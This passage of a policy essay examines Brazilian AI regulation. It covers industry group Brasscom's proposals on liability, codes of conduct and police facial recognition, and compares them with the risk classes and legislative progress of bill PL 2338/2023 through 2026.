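On liability, Gallindo asked the jurists to copy article 42 of the LGPD, which makes those who process personal data pay for the damage they cause by breaking data protection law. What victims would have to prove depends on whether that article imposes fault-based (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) or strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*).

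Gallindo read article 42 as fault-based, but its second paragraph allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to show that it was not at fault. He called this *responsabilidade subjetiva imprópria*, roughly "modified fault-based liability", and said that legal scholars and the STJ accepted it. Under such a rule, the rejected job applicant could ask the judge to make the employer prove that it had chosen and tested its software with care. If the judge refused, she would have to prove fault herself.

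Brazilian scholars disagree about whether article 42 requires fault, because the article doesn't mention it. Some consider it fault-based and treat the breach of data protection law as the fault. Others think a company that takes on the risks of processing data should be liable for the damage regardless of fault. In his slides, Gallindo supported his view with a clause that makes only the controllers directly involved in the processing jointly liable. This is weak support, because the clause is about who shares liability, and a strict liability rule could contain it too. A better argument is the power to reverse the burden of proof, which would have little purpose if the victim never had to prove fault.

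Several speakers that day had defended fault-based liability, and Filipe Medon, another of the jurists, answered them together. He pointed out that even the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020 did not adopt it in a pure form, since it presumed fault and did so only for low-risk systems. The resolution differs from Gallindo's model in that the presumption is automatic, whereas article 42 leaves it to the judge, and doesn't extend to the most dangerous systems. Yamaji accepted a reversed burden of proof but did not want to confine fault-based liability to low risks. She cited Italian judgments that had looked at whether a company took adequate precautions. Camargo, by contrast, had cited the Parliament's resolution with approval and wanted liability to follow the risk category.

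The specialists who spoke two weeks later were more critical, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). They were discussing the preference for fault in PL 21/2020, but much of what they said also applies to Gallindo's proposal. Anderson Schreiber, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, argued that if Brazilian law had any preference, it was for strict liability, which the Civil Code already applies to unusually risky activities. He also thought it would be a mistake to choose one rule for every use of AI, just as it would be for every technique in medicine. Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, added that victims would struggle to prove fault when no one could see how the system had reached its decision.

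Schreiber's comparison closely resembles Gallindo's earlier one with power stations. Gallindo thought a general technology should not have a single type of regulation, yet he recommended a single type of liability for it. His reason was that AI, like data processing, involves many companies in a chain. This is a good reason for careful rules on how the companies divide the cost, but it does not explain why a victim of a high-risk system should depend on a judge's discretion.

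The jurists' draft imposed strict liability for high-risk and prohibited systems. For all other systems, it presumed the defendant was at fault unless the defendant proved otherwise. Recruitment software was on the high-risk list, so a job applicant suing over it would not have had to prove carelessness.

Gallindo's proposal for codes of conduct, also modelled on the LGPD, fared better. He argued that bias in AI comes from the training data, and ultimately from society, and that companies could prevent it through good governance. Black and Murray were sceptical of codes on their own, because a company's voluntary commitments tend to give way when they conflict with its legal and commercial duties. They also noted that AI developers, unlike doctors, have no licensing body or long-standing professional norms. The jurists' draft let companies and their associations write codes, and allowed the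 authority to treat joining one as a sign of good faith when setting penalties. It also imposed binding duties, which meets much of Black and Murray's objection. The jurists may not have taken the idea from Gallindo, since the LGPD was an obvious model for such a law.

### Police use of facial recognition

Gallindo also asked for limits on the state's use of AI. PL 21/2020 restricted the government's power to make rules for AI but contained little about its own use of AI on citizens, and he thought the Europeans had been right to worry about that use. Bruno Bioni, the other moderator, then asked the panel about the EU's proposed ban on real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and about its exceptions. The speaker best placed to answer, Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher at the federal university UFF and at O Panóptico, was on the guest list but did not take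 part.

Gallindo stressed that his answer was personal conjecture and not Brasscom's position. He thought police could use sensitive data such as facial images in a criminal investigation if a judge authorised it, and he considered this important given the level of crime in Brazil. He called continuous monitoring of the whole of society "unthinkable" because it would violate privacy and freedom of movement. He wanted the law to specify what the state may and may not do with AI.

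Pedro Hartung, of the children's rights institute Alana, disagreed in part. He was less concerned about whether a judge had given permission than about whether the technology could identify people reliably. He cited a University of Essex study that found failures in about 89% of cases, and worried about the right of defence of adolescents accused of offences.

Hartung did not explain what the 89% measured. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people in a station, wrongly flag one in every thousand, and correctly flag 12 wanted people. The system makes 100 false matches and 12 true ones, so 89% of its alerts are wrong even though it misjudges only 0.1% of the passers-by. A judge decides whether the search is justified, but the order does not change these numbers, and the police still have to check whether the man they have stopped is the man they want. The example also makes Gallindo's distinction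 between a targeted search and mass monitoring less clear, because live cameras can only find one suspect in a crowd by scanning everybody.

The jurists' draft dealt with both concerns. It allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation linked to an individual criminal case. Police could also use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress. The federal law would have to require the responsible official to review each match before anyone acted on it. This would have guaranteed people wrongly identified by the software the human review that borrowers lost in 2019.

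## Brasscom and risk classification in PL 2338/2023, from 2023 to 2026

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco turned the jurists' draft into a bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023. Gallindo appears to have made no public statement about it, though he may have commented somewhere less visible. Affonso Nina, Brasscom's executive president, presented its case to the Senate on 25 October 2023, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Nina's remarks are not evidence of what Gallindo thought of the bill, even where the two men used the same examples. They also do not commit ABES, the software companies' association, a separate organisation that had signed the 2021 manifesto alongside Brasscom.

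### How the bill sorts AI systems

The bill classifies AI systems by risk, so the legal duties attached to a system depend on the harm it could cause in a particular use. The 2023 version required suppliers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every AI system before putting it on the market, and to keep a record of that assessment. The authority could later reclassify the system.

The bill banned a few uses that it classed as an excessive risk, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques or letting the state score citizens on their general behaviour. It allowed high-risk uses but required companies to document these systems, log their operation, test them for reliability and bias, arrange human oversight and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. For other uses, companies had only general duties, such as telling people they were dealing with AI.

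A temporary Senate committee worked on the bill from August 2023, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Senators tabled 198 amendments before the committee approved his substitute text on 5 December 2024, and 45 more before the full Senate voted five days later, according to the legislative record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Only four senators had their opposition recorded. The substitute kept the structure of risk classes but changed much of what depended on them:

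| | Bill of May 2023 | Senate text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system | Good practice for most systems; compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI |
| Banned uses | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by the state | Also autonomous weapons, predicting crime from personality traits, and producing child sexual abuse material |
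| High-risk uses | 14, including recruitment and credit scoring | Recruitment stays; credit scoring is no longer listed |
| Additions to the high-risk list | By an authority that the government would designate | By a system of regulators under ANPD coordination |
| Liability | Strict for high-risk and banned systems; presumed fault for the rest | Consumer law or the Civil Code, depending on the case; the judge may reverse the burden of proof |

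Making the preliminary assessment voluntary saves work for companies with harmless products, but it doesn't let any company opt out of the high-risk class. A company that sells recruitment software without doing the assessment still has the duties that apply to recruitment systems, but it misses an early chance to learn about them.

The change on credit scoring matters more to the refused borrower from the dispute over article 20. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk. Under the Senate's text, she would have to argue that credit was an essential service, a separate item on the list, or wait for the regulators to add credit scoring again.

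Gomes also removed social networks' content recommendation systems from the high-risk category, where an intermediate draft had placed them. This suited the Brasscom members that ran platforms, but Nina did not ask for it in his testimony, which never mentioned such systems.

### Nina's case against the bill

Nina had eight minutes as the last speaker at a hearing on AI's effects on competitiveness, education and jobs. He complained that at least one of the bills in progress was too concerned with risk. He didn't name the bill, but he almost certainly meant PL 2338/2023, since the committee's job was to examine the jurists' proposals.

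He wanted Congress to regulate the applications of AI, not the technology itself. If a company used AI to develop a new medicine, Anvisa would already regulate it. Ana Amelia Menna Barreto, of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, also told the committee to regulate uses. Gallindo had agreed with Estela Aranha on the same point the year before.

But this is a weak objection to PL 2338/2023, because the bill's risk classes are mostly lists of uses. The same image-recognition model could be high-risk in a hospital and almost free of duties on a conveyor belt of coffee beans. Nina needed to show that the bill listed the wrong uses or attached the wrong duties to them, and he showed neither.

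He objected more specifically to a regulator that would require every application to pass a screening before it reached the market. His example was software that personalises teaching, which he thought could bring Brazil a standard and reach of education that it did not have. The 2023 bill did require an assessment of every such product, but the supplier would have carried it out and would not have needed the regulator's approval before selling. "Screening" therefore makes the bill sound more like a licensing scheme than it was.

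The complaint about cost was still reasonable, because a two-person company making a spelling game would have had to classify it and document the result, with very little benefit to anyone. The Senate's text removed that duty for most systems, but Nina's testimony alone doesn't show that Brasscom caused the change.

Nina also opposed a central national agency. He argued that technology moves so quickly that Congress would be making another law in a year and discussing an agency for quantum computing in two. This is a decent argument against building a new agency around one technology, but a weaker one against the Senate's solution, which gives the coordinating role to the ANPD, an existing authority that already deals with automated decisions. André Queiroz de Andrade, who runs AI companies, told the same hearing that it made no difference whether one agency or several supervised AI, because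 AI would end up doing the inspecting. Even if he is right, somebody still has to decide which agency can impose a fine.

The weakest part of Nina's case was his claim that the risks were exaggerated. He recalled that facial recognition and predictive text had once seemed extraordinary and were now on everyone's phone, and he expected today's fears to look funny in five years. People do get used to technology, but that is little evidence that it is safe. Unlocking your own phone with your face is also very different from a police camera searching a crowd, which is why the bill treats them differently.

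Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had helped draft PL 21/2020, gave him better support. She told the senators that Brazilian courts already used 64 AI systems, mostly for tasks such as sorting and grouping cases, with no known instances of algorithmic discrimination. She acknowledged that the systems were not as transparent as they should be, which weakens her evidence somewhat, because discrimination is harder to find in systems that people can't examine properly.

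As evidence of the benefits, Nina cited Brasscom's forecast that more than R$660 billion would be invested in digital transformation from 2023 to 2026, including about R$70 billion in AI, more than either of the estimates in Gallindo's 2022 slides. He also said Brazil needed to train 160,000 technology workers a year, at least 20,000 of them in AI, for jobs paying well over twice the national average. These figures support spending on training, which Gallindo had also wanted, but they do not measure how much investment the bill would prevent. Nina offered no estimate of that, although his main warning was that the law would act as a "handbrake" on the country.

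Nina accepted that companies should follow the rules of their own sectors, including data protection law, and that Brazil needed a debate about ethical limits. The digital rights coalition CDR had objected to the earlier bills on the grounds that principles need effective mechanisms. That objection also applies to Nina's position in any sector without its own regulator.

Nina did not address who should pay for harm or how to divide duties between the developer of a system and the company using it. Both questions were important to Brasscom because many of its members sell software that other companies use. He testified more than a year before the Senate's final text, so his testimony does not show whether the changes satisfied the association.

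### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications and buys software that picks 100 of them for its recruiters to read. The supplier trained the software on the chain's past hiring, and it has learned to mark down people with gaps in their employment. Many of those people are women who stopped work to look after children.

Both versions of the bill class this system as high-risk, because their high-risk lists include filtering and evaluating job candidates, but neither bans it. The chain could not avoid this classification by arguing that a human recruiter makes the final choice, since the software has already filtered out 1,900 people whom the recruiter never sees. A program that only put all the CVs into the same format would probably not be high-risk under the Senate's text, which exempts tools that do not influence the outcome.

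The supplier would then have to document and test the software, and the chain would have to supervise how its staff used it. The impact assessment is the most useful duty here, because comparing the rejection rates of men and women with similar experience could expose the problem before the chain turned anyone away.

Under the bill, a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. This is more than article 20 of the data protection law has guaranteed since the 2019 veto. The explanation might be limited. Tauk pointed out that the bill protects trade secrets, so the supplier could keep its source code secret. Demi Getschko, head of NIC.br, which runs Brazil's internet domain, doubted that anyone could say why a system that learns had reached a particular decision.

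Getschko is right that the software's inner workings may be impossible to follow. But the chain could remove the employment gap from her CV, run the software again and see whether she makes the top 100. That would tell her what she most needs to know without revealing any code. Getschko himself would have been very careful about letting AI make critical decisions at all, and mentioned credit analysis as an area where it could go wrong.

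If the applicant sued under the 2023 bill, she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the Senate's text, she would rely on the Civil Code because she is not a consumer. The judge could require the companies to prove they had been careful, or could find the activity risky enough for strict liability, but she wouldn't know in advance which would apply.

Under the use-by-use approach that Gallindo defended in 2022, her case would closely resemble the refused borrower's. She alone bears the loss, which points to liability after the event, with no special duties beforehand.

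The answer changes if other employers buy the same software. Suppose screening systems wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and 1,000 suitable people each apply to three chains. If the three systems make their mistakes independently, about one person will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the chains share one system with the same settings, the same 100 people will be rejected by all three. Each employer's error rate would still be 10%, so none of them would notice anything unusual.

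Gallindo's approach could address this, because he accepted systemic risk as a reason to regulate in advance. But detecting that risk requires a regulator that can look across all employers, and recruitment has no equivalent of Anvisa. The Senate's text fills this gap by giving the ANPD full powers over economic activities that lack a regulator. For recruitment, the bill's approach is therefore better than Gallindo's reliance on existing agencies.

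### The 2022 proposals beside the Senate's text

The table compares Gallindo's requests to the jurists with the text the Senate passed. "Adopted" means only that the text matches his request, since others asked for several of the same things.

| Gallindo's proposal in 2022 | Result | What the Senate's text does |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI as software | Rejected | Defines it as a machine-based system that infers how to produce results |
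| List the techniques that count as AI | Rejected | Uses a general definition, close to the OECD's |
| Regulate through existing agencies | Partly adopted | Keeps the sector regulators but puts the ANPD in charge of coordination |
| Create an advisory council | Partly adopted | Creates a council of regulators and a committee of experts |
| Avoid rigid risk categories | Partly adopted | Fixes the classes but lets regulators add high-risk uses |
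| Intervene ex post as far as possible | Rejected for high-risk uses | Imposes duties before use, with few for other systems |
| Copy the data protection law on liability | Partly adopted | Lets judges reverse the burden of proof, but does not make fault the general rule |
| Recognise codes of conduct | Adopted | Encourages self-regulation and codes of good practice |
| Limit the state's use of AI | Adopted | Bans social scoring and restricts live biometric identification |

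On liability, the Senate moved towards Gallindo after the jurists had gone the other way.

The committee held a hearing devoted to self-regulation on 4 September 2024, at which Brasscom did not speak. According to Senado Federal, the speakers were a lawyer in private practice and people from the industry confederation CNI, the Rio institute ITS and two policy organisations in Washington.

### Waiting for the Chamber

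The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Chamber gave it to a special committee led by Luisa Canziani, who had been rapporteur for PL 21/2020, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. At a conference in Lisbon in June 2026, Ribeiro called for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests a law that is easy to update, which would fit with Gallindo's objection to rigid categories. Such a law could also worry companies if it let regulators change companies' duties at short notice.

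Ribeiro had not finished his report when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on 9 June that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. This was sensible, since the senators would have the final say on any changes. The delay left the Senate's text as the only version that either chamber had passed.

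By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) said this left companies in a regulatory vacuum, although they still had to meet the electoral court's strict and immediate requirements for that year's campaign. The delay therefore left businesses uncertain about future rules more than it gave them the light regulation Nina had asked for.

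The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress had a separate bill on AI governance in the public sector, PL 846/2026, which overlaps with Gallindo's request for rules on the state's own use of AI.

After the elections, JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) predicted that AI regulation would return to the government's agenda in President Lula's next term, and pointed to a changed balance of power in Congress. The government seemed to want faster progress. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November that the AI bill was a priority for the end of the year and awaiting a vote in the Chamber.

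Six days later, *Desenrola, big techs e bets* (Alves, 2026) listed the priorities as the debt-relief programme Desenrola, big tech, betting and the 2027 budget, but not AI. The big tech item had moved forward by 3 December, when Motta celebrated the Chamber's approval of a bill on digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). That bill concerns competition between platforms and settles none of the questions about risk classes in PL 2338/2023.
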